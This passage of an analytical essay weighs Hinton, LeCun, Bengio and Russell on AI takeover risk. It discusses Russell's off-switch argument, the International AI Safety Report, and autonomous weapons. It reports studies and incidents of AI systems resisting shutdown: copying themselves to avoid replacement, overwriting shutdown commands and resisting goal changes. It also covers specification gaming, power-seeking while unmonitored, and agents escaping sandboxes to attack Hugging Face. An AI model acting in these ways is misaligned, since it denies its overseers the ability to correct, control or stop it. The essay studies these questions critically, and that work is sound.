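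The article also suggests that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. In spotted hyenas, however, females usually dominate males even though adult males have more testosterone. A 2019 study in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater found that the hyena with more allies to call on usually won conflicts.

LeCun wrote with Zador, which is roughly what Ballantyne recommends, although Zador studies brains, not animal societies. But even a specialist in animal societies couldn't say what AI systems will do. These systems learn from text by people, who did evolve, and they may copy human ambitions from it. A machine might also seek power as a means to some other goal.

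### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell made this last argument while discussing the article online, in an exchange that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, and a person who might switch it off. If the robot can disable that person, it will. As Parlons Futur quotes him, the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to do this, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

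Russell called this a simple mathematical observation. Suppose the robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and the person switches it off first with probability *p*. Its expected score is 1 − *p* if it leaves the switch alone, and 1 − *c* if it disables the switch, where *c* is what it loses for the effort. So it does better by disabling the switch whenever *c* is smaller than *p*.

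LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, and that engineers could add more safeguards later. In this example, a safeguard is a penalty *g* for disabling the switch, which lowers the robot's score to 1 − *c* − *g*. Because *p* can't exceed 1, any penalty above 1 is enough to make disabling the switch score lower than leaving it alone.

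Russell is right that a robot without a safeguard has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, and LeCun is right that a designer can correct this by adding a penalty. But the penalty covers only the behavior the designer thought of. A robot that loses points for touching the switch could instead lock the kitchen door to keep people away from it. AI safety experiments are needed to find out whether engineers can anticipate enough of these tricks.

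### What tests of AI systems have found

Hinton believes AI systems already try to survive. In a lecture at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025, he described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after researchers said they would replace it. He concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do".

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) went back to the transcripts of the test, which Apollo Research had run. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. They had also given it an invented company email. The email said the chatbot was being replaced because the company no longer wanted to promote renewable energy, and it spelled out how the chatbot might copy itself.

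Hinton should have mentioned these instructions, because without them the story sounds like a machine developing a will to live. But they don't refute his argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on such a will. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) also attributes such behaviour to the pursuit of goals rather than a survival instinct. So even if LeCun is right that the systems have no such instinct, they may still resist being switched off.

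In Quanta's article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects that a person asked for a cup of coffee, unlike the imagined robot, doesn't start accumulating the world's resources. That is true, but people care about many things besides the coffee, including what others think of them. Her example shows that safeguards can work, which supports LeCun's case, but it doesn't show that a machine could do without them.

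*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and finds weak evidence for it in both. In one of them, Lynch and colleagues put 16 models into invented emergencies where a model could protect its goals only by doing something harmful. The models may just have been solving the problem they were given. Neither study tested for less visible methods of self-preservation, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources.

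Two studies from 2026 tested models on more ordinary tasks. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) had models manage a Linux system and looked for five kinds of power-seeking, including acquiring resources and hiding their actions. They estimated that each model sought power between 0 and about 5% of the time. When they explicitly told models to seek power, their test caught it every time, so the low rates aren't a sign that the test misses power-seeking.

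In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran ten models 1,680 times in total, varying whether anyone was monitoring them and whether they had an honest way to finish the task. Most of the models broke instructions to do something more useful for their goals, but only rarely. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of these cases, and three of the tasks accounted for 84.9%.

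These results support LeCun more than most press coverage of AI would suggest. Current models seldom seek power in everyday work, and the large differences between them suggest that training can reduce it. But he and Zador made a stronger claim in 2019, that an AI wouldn't want to take over. Companies run these models so many times that even rare behaviour will happen often. The tests also can't show what much more capable systems would do.

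### Objectives within guardrails

LeCun's proposed remedy is "objective-driven AI", a system that chooses its actions by optimising an objective with built-in guardrails. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun* reports that he considers empathy and submission to humans the two essential guardrails. The Decoder reports that he would add many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

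Hinton's position is closer to LeCun's than their public quarrel suggests. According to Fortune (2025), Hinton proposed in August 2025 giving AI systems "maternal instincts" so that they would protect people as a mother protects her baby. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea. Both want to build care for people into AI systems, but LeCun is much more confident that engineers will succeed.

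AI safety researchers could test whether his confidence is justified by building such a system and trying to make it misbehave. So far they can mostly test language models, which LeCun said on the podcast "are not controllable". In Seoul he said companies can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. This is a smaller claim, because an AI agent can do damage without giving one. The agents that companies use today are built on language models, so LeCun's best argument for safety applies mainly to systems that hardly anyone has yet.

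The available evidence suggests that setting the right objective is hard. Azarm and Wei found that specification gaming, where a system satisfies the wording of its task but not the purpose, was a more pronounced problem than power-seeking. They also found models resisting changes to their goals, which counts against LeCun's plan to add safeguards later. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, describes a test in which models had to shut down halfway through a set of maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to.

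*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that LeCun's own design has the same difficulty. The design includes a module of built-in drives, and one suggested drive would reward the machine for perceiving joy in people nearby, to encourage empathy. Someone would have to write a program that recognises joy. If it responds to smiles, the machine could earn its reward by getting people to smile, whether or not they are happy.

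LeCun blames July's attack on Hugging Face on bad engineering. He told Forlini that OpenAI's agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He is probably right that the agents were not trying to dominate anyone. METR's investigators thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. But nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. A sandbox is also a guardrail, and a leading AI company failed to build one that worked, which should make LeCun less sure that the industry will get harder guardrails right.

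### Whether AI will become safe as aircraft did

LeCun compares people who want to control superhuman AI now to someone in 1925 who urgently wanted to make transatlantic jets safe. In a post reprinted in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, he says this would have been difficult before anyone had invented the turbojet or flown the Atlantic non-stop. (John Alcock and Arthur Brown had in fact flown it non-stop in 1919.) He says aircraft became safe through decades of careful engineering, without any "magical recipe".

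Historians of engineering would confirm much of this. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Two broke up in flight within three months in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure thousands of times, and found that metal fatigue had torn the cabin open. Later designers learned from the result.

Gradual improvement in aircraft safety depended on people surviving failures and being able to study them. The Comet's failures killed dozens of people but left wreckage to examine, and aviation authorities could ground the aircraft until somebody understood the fault. LeCun thinks it is "ridiculous" to suppose that a slight mistake with AI would kill us all, because he expects systems to improve slowly enough for engineers to correct each one. If AI improves too quickly for that, the comparison with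 aircraft is much less reassuring.

He also says on the podcast that AI needs no specific safety provisions, because making a turbojet better already makes it safer. His own example of twin-engine jets crossing oceans suggests otherwise. From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport. The regulator extended the limit to two hours in 1985, once jet engines had a long record of reliability, and later to three. In Seoul he said that AI would be safer than building jets with proper safety standards in place for AI, so he may accept more outside control than his podcast remarks imply.

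Other engineers have been less successful. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls that engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 because cold could damage the seals in its rockets. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

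### Reassurance crosses the same boundaries

LeCun's confident reassurance takes him into the same fields as Hinton's confident alarm, as the table shows.

| Subject | Hinton | LeCun | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI will seek | Survival, as a means to other goals | No domination unless someone builds it in | AI safety researchers |
| Who will win a conflict | Less intelligent beings seldom control more intelligent ones | Good AI systems will defeat rogue ones | Computer security and military specialists |
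| Whether people will act in time | World leaders will take notice after a disaster | Engineers will correct mistakes as they go | Political scientists, historians of engineering |

LeCun's task is easier in one respect, because he needs only one of his three reasons to hold. As an illustration with invented numbers, if each reason independently had a 90% chance of being enough to prevent a takeover, the chance that all three would fail would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand.

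But guardrails and gradual engineering both depend on having time to find mistakes. If rapid progress would defeat both at once, the chance of total failure rises to 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a hundred. LeCun has put the risk of extinction below 1%, so he needs good evidence that his reasons don't share a weakness.

LeCun expects society to counter malicious uses of AI. He predicts on the podcast that "my smart AI police" will stop "your rogue AI", and that personal AI assistants will filter out propaganda as email programs filter out spam. He thinks no country or company will get far ahead because discoveries spread quickly. That may be true, but it is a forecast about industry, espionage and defence. The AI police would also have to trace attacks to their source faster than OpenAI did in July.

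### Are AI builders the wrong experts?

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that accomplished AI researchers dismiss the danger because their expertise is in other subjects. Most work on narrow topics such as computer vision or neural networks, and he says this no more makes them experts on AI safety than knowing all about cement makes someone an expert on where to put emergency exits.

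The charge of epistemic trespassing fits LeCun fairly well, but it also fits Hinton, by his own account of his career. Yampolskiy raises the point about "wrong experts" only to explain why people are sceptical, although he says that people without the right expertise comment on both sides. A background in neural networks is as good a reason to discount Hinton's warning as it is to discount LeCun's reassurance. The charge doesn't apply to Russell, whose field includes AI safety.

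Hinton's best defence is that he relies on people who do study AI safety, such as Christiano. LeCun attacks such people more often than he relies on them. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push" and described effective altruists in AI laboratories as paranoid. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he also accused those who warn of catastrophe of "an enormous superiority complex". He may be right about some of them, but their motives don't determine whether Russell's argument about the coffee robot is correct. Ballantyne would ask LeCun to explain why their evidence is no help.

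Yampolskiy's authority also has limits. He compares people who doubt AI risk to people who deny climate change, and appeals to a consensus among AI safety researchers. But that consensus is weaker evidence than agreement among climatologists, because of the self-selection that Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. He also admits that nobody can test superintelligent systems yet, because they don't exist. Expertise in one part of safety may not extend to another, just as, in his own comparison, someone who knows where to put emergency exits may not know how soon the fire brigade will arrive.

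### Does a dire claim need less evidence?

The philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. Emergency doctors send many healthy people for heart tests because missing a heart attack is so much worse than an unnecessary test. So he thinks someone who wants to dismiss the risk of extinction needs far stronger evidence than someone who wants it investigated.

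Price uses commercial aviation to suggest how strong LeCun's case would need to be. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. Price treats this as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that threatens the species. LeCun's "below 1%" is compatible with a risk 100,000 times as high. To pass Price's test, LeCun would need to be confident to one part in 10 million, and his arguments about orangutans and turbojets don't come close to justifying that.

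The obvious objection is that this favours any claim that is frightening enough. Suppose a safety measure would remove the risk completely but do society about as much harm as 800 deaths. If the disaster would kill 8 billion people, the measure is worthwhile at any probability above 800 ÷ 8 billion, or one in 10 million. Counting a thousand times as many future people who would never be born lowers the threshold to one in 10 billion. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who demands your wallet in exchange for an astronomical reward that you can't quite rule out.

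Price replies that we should consider the expertise of those making the claim, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply works against a random mugger but less well here, because the expertise is in dispute and Hinton calls his own numbers gut feelings.

Frightening claims can also support opposite policies. LeCun told Fridman that the concentration of power through proprietary AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else". He fears that a few companies could control what everyone reads and hears, so he wants developers to publish their models openly. Some people who fear an AI takeover want to restrict access to powerful models instead. Under Price's principle, we should take both dangers seriously, but the principle gives us no way to choose between the policies.

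It is most useful as a rule for deciding what to investigate. It gives governments a good reason to fund research into AI takeover even if they think LeCun is probably right, but it doesn't make Hinton's 10% estimate more accurate.

### A layperson and three laureates

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for the same line of research, but Hinton and Bengio consider advanced AI very dangerous and LeCun doesn't. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that a mature technical field wouldn't be so divided about its own machines. It contrasts AI experts with the scientists who built the atomic bomb, nearly all of whom would have agreed that a nuclear war could be a global catastrophe.

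The division suggests that the field is immature, and it certainly doesn't show that AI is safe. But immaturity is also a reason to doubt confident predictions of doom. The website promotes a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a science this young can't support that much certainty.

One of Goldman's tests for a layperson in this position is to watch how the experts argue, since even someone who can't follow the technical details may notice that one side never answers the other. LeCun did answer Russell in 2019, so the website's claim that sceptics merely wave the concerns aside is unfair to him. But a careful listener would still mark LeCun down for replying on the podcast mainly to the weaker argument that intelligent species always dominate others, and Hinton for leaving the crucial instructions out of his story about the chatbot.

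Counting experts gives two against one, and some arithmetic shows how much depends on whether the two are independent. Suppose each laureate has a 70% chance of being right and the listener starts undecided. If they reached their views independently, the majority is right with probability

(0.7² × 0.3) ÷ (0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 0.7.

If Bengio had adopted Hinton's view, only two independent opinions would be left, one on each side, and the probability would be 50%. Bengio's view is probably partly independent of Hinton's, since they are old colleagues who can each think for themselves. The wider field is also split.

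A layperson could also ask what qualified judges think of the experts. That helps very little here, because the Turing Award committee honoured all three for their work on neural networks, and there is no prize for being right about AI takeover.

We can learn slightly more from interests and biases. LeCun's company gives him an interest in the debate, but he was making the same arguments in 2019, long before he founded it. At the time he worked for Facebook, which had its own reasons to prefer calm. To raise the alarm, Hinton had to say that part of his life's work might be a mistake, which is some evidence that he is sincere, though sincere people are often wrong.

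Goldman trusts track records most, because anyone can check a prediction once it comes due, even if only an expert could have made it. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse can convince people who know no astronomy. Hinton was wrong about radiologists, and LeCun was wrong when he said in January 2022 that no model trained only on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. Neither mistake is much evidence about whether AI will try to take power.

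LeCun could still build a relevant record. If AMI Labs produces a system that pursues its objectives within guardrails, he could publish how often he expects it to fail the SysAdmin and shutdown tests, then let outside researchers run them.

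## Bengio and the International AI Safety Report

Bengio agrees with Hinton that AI is dangerous, but he has done more than Hinton or LeCun to have people from other fields check his claims about it. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned in 2023 and which more than 100 experts helped produce. He therefore has a good claim to what Ballantyne calls an easement.

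### Bengio's change of view

For most of his career, Bengio thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. In the 2023 blog post *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He followed the argument but still felt good about his own work because the danger seemed distant.

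When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two it had impressed him. GPT-4 then showed clear progress on deliberate reasoning, which he had been trying to add to neural networks for years. OpenAI had probably achieved this mostly with more computing power and more or better training. Bengio now estimated with 90% confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away, and he signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

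Bengio changed his mind about capability first, on evidence he was well placed to judge, but his new estimate was rough. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, another post from 2023, gives the same 5 to 20 years as a 95% range for superhuman AI rather than human-level AI. This fits his expectation that superhuman AI will quickly follow human-level AI, but someone who had just been so surprised might have chosen a wider range.

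Bengio is unusually open about his motives. He writes about his love for his grandson, who was 20 months old at the time, and says some days he wishes he could brush away his thoughts about AI risk. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he compares realizing the danger to hearing that he had been building a bomb. He thinks biases probably still affect his judgment, and he asks people on both sides of the debate to avoid overconfident statements. He considers it a mistake to be certain of doom or to ridicule other people's fears as science fiction, as LeCun did in Seoul three years later.

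AI researchers can usually run experiments before they draw conclusions. Bengio writes, more clearly than Hinton or LeCun has, that to forecast AI's effects on society they have to reason more like social scientists, which makes their answers more uncertain. This is close to Ballantyne's idea of a hybridized question, and it suggests that social scientists should have a large part in making these forecasts.

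Bengio founded the laboratory LawZero to develop AI with no goals of its own. He had described the idea in his FAQ, saying he was quite confident that researchers could build a safe "oracle" that only answers questions. But he added that anyone could turn the oracle into an agent by wrapping a simple program around it, as somebody had already done with ChatGPT. So even if LawZero succeeds technically, safety will still depend on laws and institutions to prevent misuse.

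### A sum that needs several fields

In the FAQ, Bengio warns readers that he is not an ethics expert. He then invites AI and policy experts to put probabilities on four statements, all of which assume no major new regulation:

- A: within ten years, we will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
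- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people didn't intend.
- D: even if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

With invented values of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, the risk is 0.6 × 0.65 × 0.2, or about 8%. If the defences work 95% of the time instead of 80%, the risk falls to about 2%. Machine-learning researchers can say a lot about A and something about C, but they know much less about how many people would want to cause a catastrophe, or whether hospitals and police forces could cope with one.

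Bengio writes that answering the poll requires expertise in several areas, "not just in AI". The answers he cites from AI researchers he consulted are about how soon superhuman AI might arrive, which is the part they know about.

He is less careful when he adds that cutting the number of people with access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost the same factor. If each user has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a disaster is almost certain with ten million users and has about a 1% chance with 10,000, so the restriction reduces the risk by a factor of only about 100. Bengio's figure is right only if the overall risk is small to begin with.

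### Who wrote and checked the Safety Report

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for the first edition. As chair, Bengio appointed the writers and a group of senior advisers and had the final say on scope and wording. Governments separately nominated an advisory panel.

The second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists 33 writers besides Bengio. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and then the senior advisers, the government panel, companies and civil-society groups commented on a full draft. The writers used the comments where they thought it appropriate.

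The Safety Report gives each person's employer but not their discipline. This table sorts the 24 senior advisers by the field they are best known for.

| Main field | Senior advisers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and engineering | 17, including Hinton, Russell and Narayanan | 71% |
| Law and technology policy | 4 | 17% |
| Political science and sociology | 2 | 8% |
| Economics | 1 (Acemoglu) | 4% |

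None of the 24 specializes mainly in military or national security, although the computer scientist Nick Jennings once advised the British government on national security.

The writers are harder to sort by field because many work between disciplines. Eighteen were at universities or research institutes and 12 at think tanks and similar groups, most of which specialize in AI. They include Sam Manning, who studies AI's effects on workers, the computer security researcher Vasilios Mavroudis, two biosecurity specialists and at least two philosophers. Autor was an informal reviewer, so he and Acemoglu, two of the five economists LeCun told people to trust, had a chance to correct the Safety Report.

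According to the UK government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report*, the government panel in July 2025 consisted mostly of technology officials, science advisers and computer scientists. It also included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, but the report's 2026 edition doesn't name the United States among the 29 countries that nominated members.

Narayanan was a senior adviser to the report and Kapoor was one of its writers, even though both think nobody should base policy on estimates of existential risk. Their participation is to Bengio's credit, because acceptance of his work outside his field means more when it comes from critics who began with doubts. LeCun isn't among the contributors, though Meta, his former employer, was one of the companies that reviewed the draft.

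Still, a chair who chooses his own critics may choose people who tend to agree with him. The United Nations recruited its scientific panel on AI through an open call, which drew more than 2,600 applications for 40 places. If the Safety Report chose its senior advisers that way, and reserved half the places for economists, political scientists and security specialists, Bengio would have a stronger justification for addressing questions outside his field.

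### Disagreement and probabilities

Under the 2024 rules, only members of the government panel could have their remaining objections to a near-final draft printed in a footnote or an appendix.

In the main text, Bengio and colleagues describe the competing views and explain why people hold them. They write that some experts think it implausible that AI systems will escape human control with no clear way to regain it, while others think this loss of control is likely enough to deserve attention. They trace the disagreement to different expectations of what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will use it. This explanation is more useful than an average of expert opinion, because readers can use it to decide which kind of expert to ask. But Bengio and colleagues don't say how many experts hold each view, so a reader can't tell an even split from a few dissenters.

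The Safety Report gives no probability for loss of control, and the probabilities it does give are mostly about capability. In one pilot study, participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median answer was 20% among experts in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform people on month-long research projects. The Safety Report also contains four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which AI progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. All four are described as plausible, so a government could justify preparing for whichever costs least.

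Some of the forecasts soon looked too cautious. Experts gave an even chance that AI would answer 55% of the undergraduate-level questions on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI said its GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the test's hardest tier.

A report that takes a year to write will always leave out recent evidence. Bengio and his colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems at the time couldn't cause a loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't refute that conclusion, because OpenAI regained control of its agents. But they also wrote that AI agents couldn't yet operate autonomously for as long as a loss of control would require, and that claim now needs to be rechecked.

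### What Bengio says elsewhere

Bengio goes further than the Safety Report when he speaks for himself. In July 2023 he told ABC News in Australia that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. The report contains no comparable figure, and according to its disclaimer the text doesn't necessarily represent the chair's views.

A chair is entitled to his own opinions, but listeners may wrongly think his colleagues have checked them. When a newspaper introduces Bengio as the chair of an international scientific assessment and then quotes his 20%, the number seems to have the backing of more than 100 experts, although it is only his own estimate.

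On jobs, the Safety Report is closer to Acemoglu and Autor than to Hinton. It reports the same mixed evidence, with no effect on overall employment but fewer openings for young workers in exposed occupations. It says economists disagree about the future mainly because they differ on whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear.

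Seven months later, Bengio signed a paper that lists "large-scale labor disruption" among the harms AI could cause faster than society can adapt. The paper is about what would happen if AI progress suddenly became much faster, so it doesn't contradict the earlier text. But a reader who sees only the headline would get a much gloomier idea of what Bengio knows about employment.

### The paper on an intelligence explosion

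In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI took over the work of improving AI. They define an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less. The paper has 22 authors, according to the Korean journalist 최 (2026) in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망*. They include Bengio, Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. The Greek site InfoCom reports that Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity.

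The group comes from a wider range of fields than the Safety Report's senior advisers. Of the 12 authors listed with the summary, about five come from outside computer science, including the economist Anton Korinek, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and Christoph Winter, who works on law. Manning, who helped write the Safety Report, is also one of them.

They begin their argument with automation that has already happened. Anthropic said that in August 2026 its AI systems did 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI. Since companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more workers, and these systems could build better successors.

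Whether this becomes an explosion depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI systems take 12 months to double their own research ability. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, all the doublings that occur before some physical limit stops them fit within 40 months (12 ÷ (1 − 0.7)). If each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, five of them take more than seven years.

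Economists have studied similar questions in other industries. Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. AI may be different because the number of researchers could grow explosively. Still, the "explosion" in the paper's title is partly a claim about the economics of research, so it helps that Korinek is an author.

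Chan and colleagues hedge nearly all their claims. Their summary uses "could" a dozen times and gives no probability. According to InfoCom, which cites Axios, they concede that hardware limits, hard-to-automate work and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. They still say preliminary evidence suggests that AI could overcome these obstacles.

Other researchers are divided about this. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, but they also work among people who expect rapid progress, so either group could be right.

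The recommendations are much firmer than the forecast. Chan and colleagues want governments to place auditors inside AI companies, require reports on how much research AI does, consider a "speed limit" on new capabilities and prepare emergency plans. They also want governments to make clear how deterrence would apply, so that one state's lead doesn't start a war. None of the 12 named authors is known mainly for work on deterrence.

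### Why a small chance might be enough

In the FAQ, Bengio argues for acting even if nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. He gives much the same reason as Price: extinction would be so terrible that even a small chance of it deserves preventive measures. He also distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain". When a disaster seems broadly plausible but the details are unclear, he thinks we should work out the details instead of dismissing it.

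Bengio illustrates the argument with a disagreement between two physicists. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and considered it conservative to play that down. Leo Szilard considered it conservative to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio concludes that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but that decision-makers should sometimes act before the evidence is conclusive.

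The distinction is sound, but the example is less helpful than it looks. Physicists could settle by experiment whether a chain reaction was possible, and Fermi did so in 1942. As another precaution, Szilard and Albert Einstein drafted the letter that urged President Roosevelt to take atomic research seriously because Germany might build a bomb. Germany never came close, but the United States built one, which shows that a precaution can help create the danger it was meant to prevent.

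The argument needs several premises, and only one of them belongs squarely to machine learning.

| Premise | Who could best judge it |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI may arrive soon | Machine-learning researchers |
| Someone may misuse it or lose control of it | AI safety researchers, security specialists |
| Existing defences may fail | Security and public health specialists |
| Extinction is bad enough to justify acting on a small chance | Philosophers, and the public |
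| The proposed rules would reduce the danger | Political scientists, lawyers |
| The rules wouldn't do comparable harm | Economists, political scientists |

The last premise matters most when the proposed rules are severe. Even a small chance of disaster doesn't justify every measure against it. A measure that lowers the chance of one catastrophe from 5% to 4.5% does more harm than good if it makes another, equally bad catastrophe one percentage point more likely.

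In his FAQ, Bengio addresses the objection that fear of extinction could lead governments to watch everyone all the time. He answers that democracy and human rights themselves reduce the risk, because authoritarian rulers lack the checks that help governments decide wisely. He would also like neutral international organisations to hold the most powerful AI. These views are reasonable, and he could easily find political scientists who share them, but his knowledge of neural networks gives them no extra weight.

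Some critics compare Bengio's argument to Pascal's wager, which raises the same problem as Pascal's mugging. Like Price, Bengio replies that the probabilities aren't minute, in his 2024 post *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. The argument therefore again depends on the fields in the table.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some of Bengio's colleagues think the attention to extinction is harmful. In July 2023 Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, all of Mila, the AI institute in Montreal that Bengio founded, published *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. They argued that an AI system would depend on people to keep its hardware running, so it would gain little by wiping them out. They wanted society to focus on the damage AI was already doing or would soon do.

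They draw on biology and economics in their argument about dependence, so they were outside their main fields too. The argument also doesn't cover a system that people have used to spread a virus. But they don't need the argument for their complaint about attention.

Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* quotes a similar complaint from the journalist Alex Reisner, who had heard Bengio speak about AI that might deceive its makers or help powerful people sway public opinion. Reisner noticed that Bengio didn't mention the fake videos already swaying public opinion or seriously discuss the harm chatbots may do to some users' mental health. Zeynep Tufekci made much the same criticism of AI researchers in general in a speech called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?"

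Bengio replies that we can address both present harms and future risks, just as we wouldn't ignore a future rise in sea level because climate change is already causing droughts. Many of the remedies are the same, since audits and public oversight can catch both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. He can also point to his work on a declaration about responsible AI in Montreal, years before he began to worry about extinction. In his view, alarm about extinction has done more than any earlier effort to make politicians discuss regulation, which also helps against present harms.

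Some evidence supports his side. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more anyway. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show whether money, researchers or parliamentary time has moved from one problem to the other, and these are more limited than people's capacity to worry.

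The International AI Safety Report contains evidence for both sides. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio and his colleagues limited the 2026 edition to risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities" and dropped these subjects, partly because the United Nations panel was to take up the broader ones. But the 2026 edition has whole sections on fraud, fake sexual images, manipulation and lonely people who rely on AI companions, so Reisner's complaint fits Bengio's public speaking better than the report he chairs.

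Critics of existential-risk claims have mostly written for newspapers and magazines. Few academic papers develop their case at length, though the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon published one in 2022. This puts the critics at a disadvantage in an assessment that mainly summarises published research. Bengio could partly offset this by asking a few of them to write a section of the next edition.

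## Russell on autonomous weapons, and forecasts of arms races and treaties

Of the four scientists, Russell has worked longest on a question about governments. Since 2013 he has campaigned for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can choose and attack people without further human intervention. In November 2017 he took *Slaughterbots*, a short film he had helped make, to a United Nations meeting in Geneva.

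In the film, the head of an arms company shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. He boasts that a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of the US Congress and student activists. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he had wanted to show that autonomy alone makes even a small weapon a means of mass killing, "because you can launch as many as you want".

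Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former soldier, replied a month later in IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) that the film was "very much science fiction". He had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, according to Crowder's *Don’t fear the robopocalypse* (2018). Scharre accepted that the technology existed but, as quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), objected to four other assumptions: that governments will mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence works against them, that governments can't keep them from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks.

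Russell and three colleagues answered Scharre in January 2018, in an article that *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) excerpts at length. The two sides agreed about most of the engineering, so they argued mainly about response and outcome, on which Scharre was the specialist.

### Feasibility

Researchers in Russell's field predicted the engineering well. Russell (2022) recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that when he addressed diplomats in Geneva in 2015, arms-control campaigners were saying that autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, while his robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops". At the film's premiere, Russia's ambassador angrily told him that such weapons couldn't exist for another 25 or 30 years.

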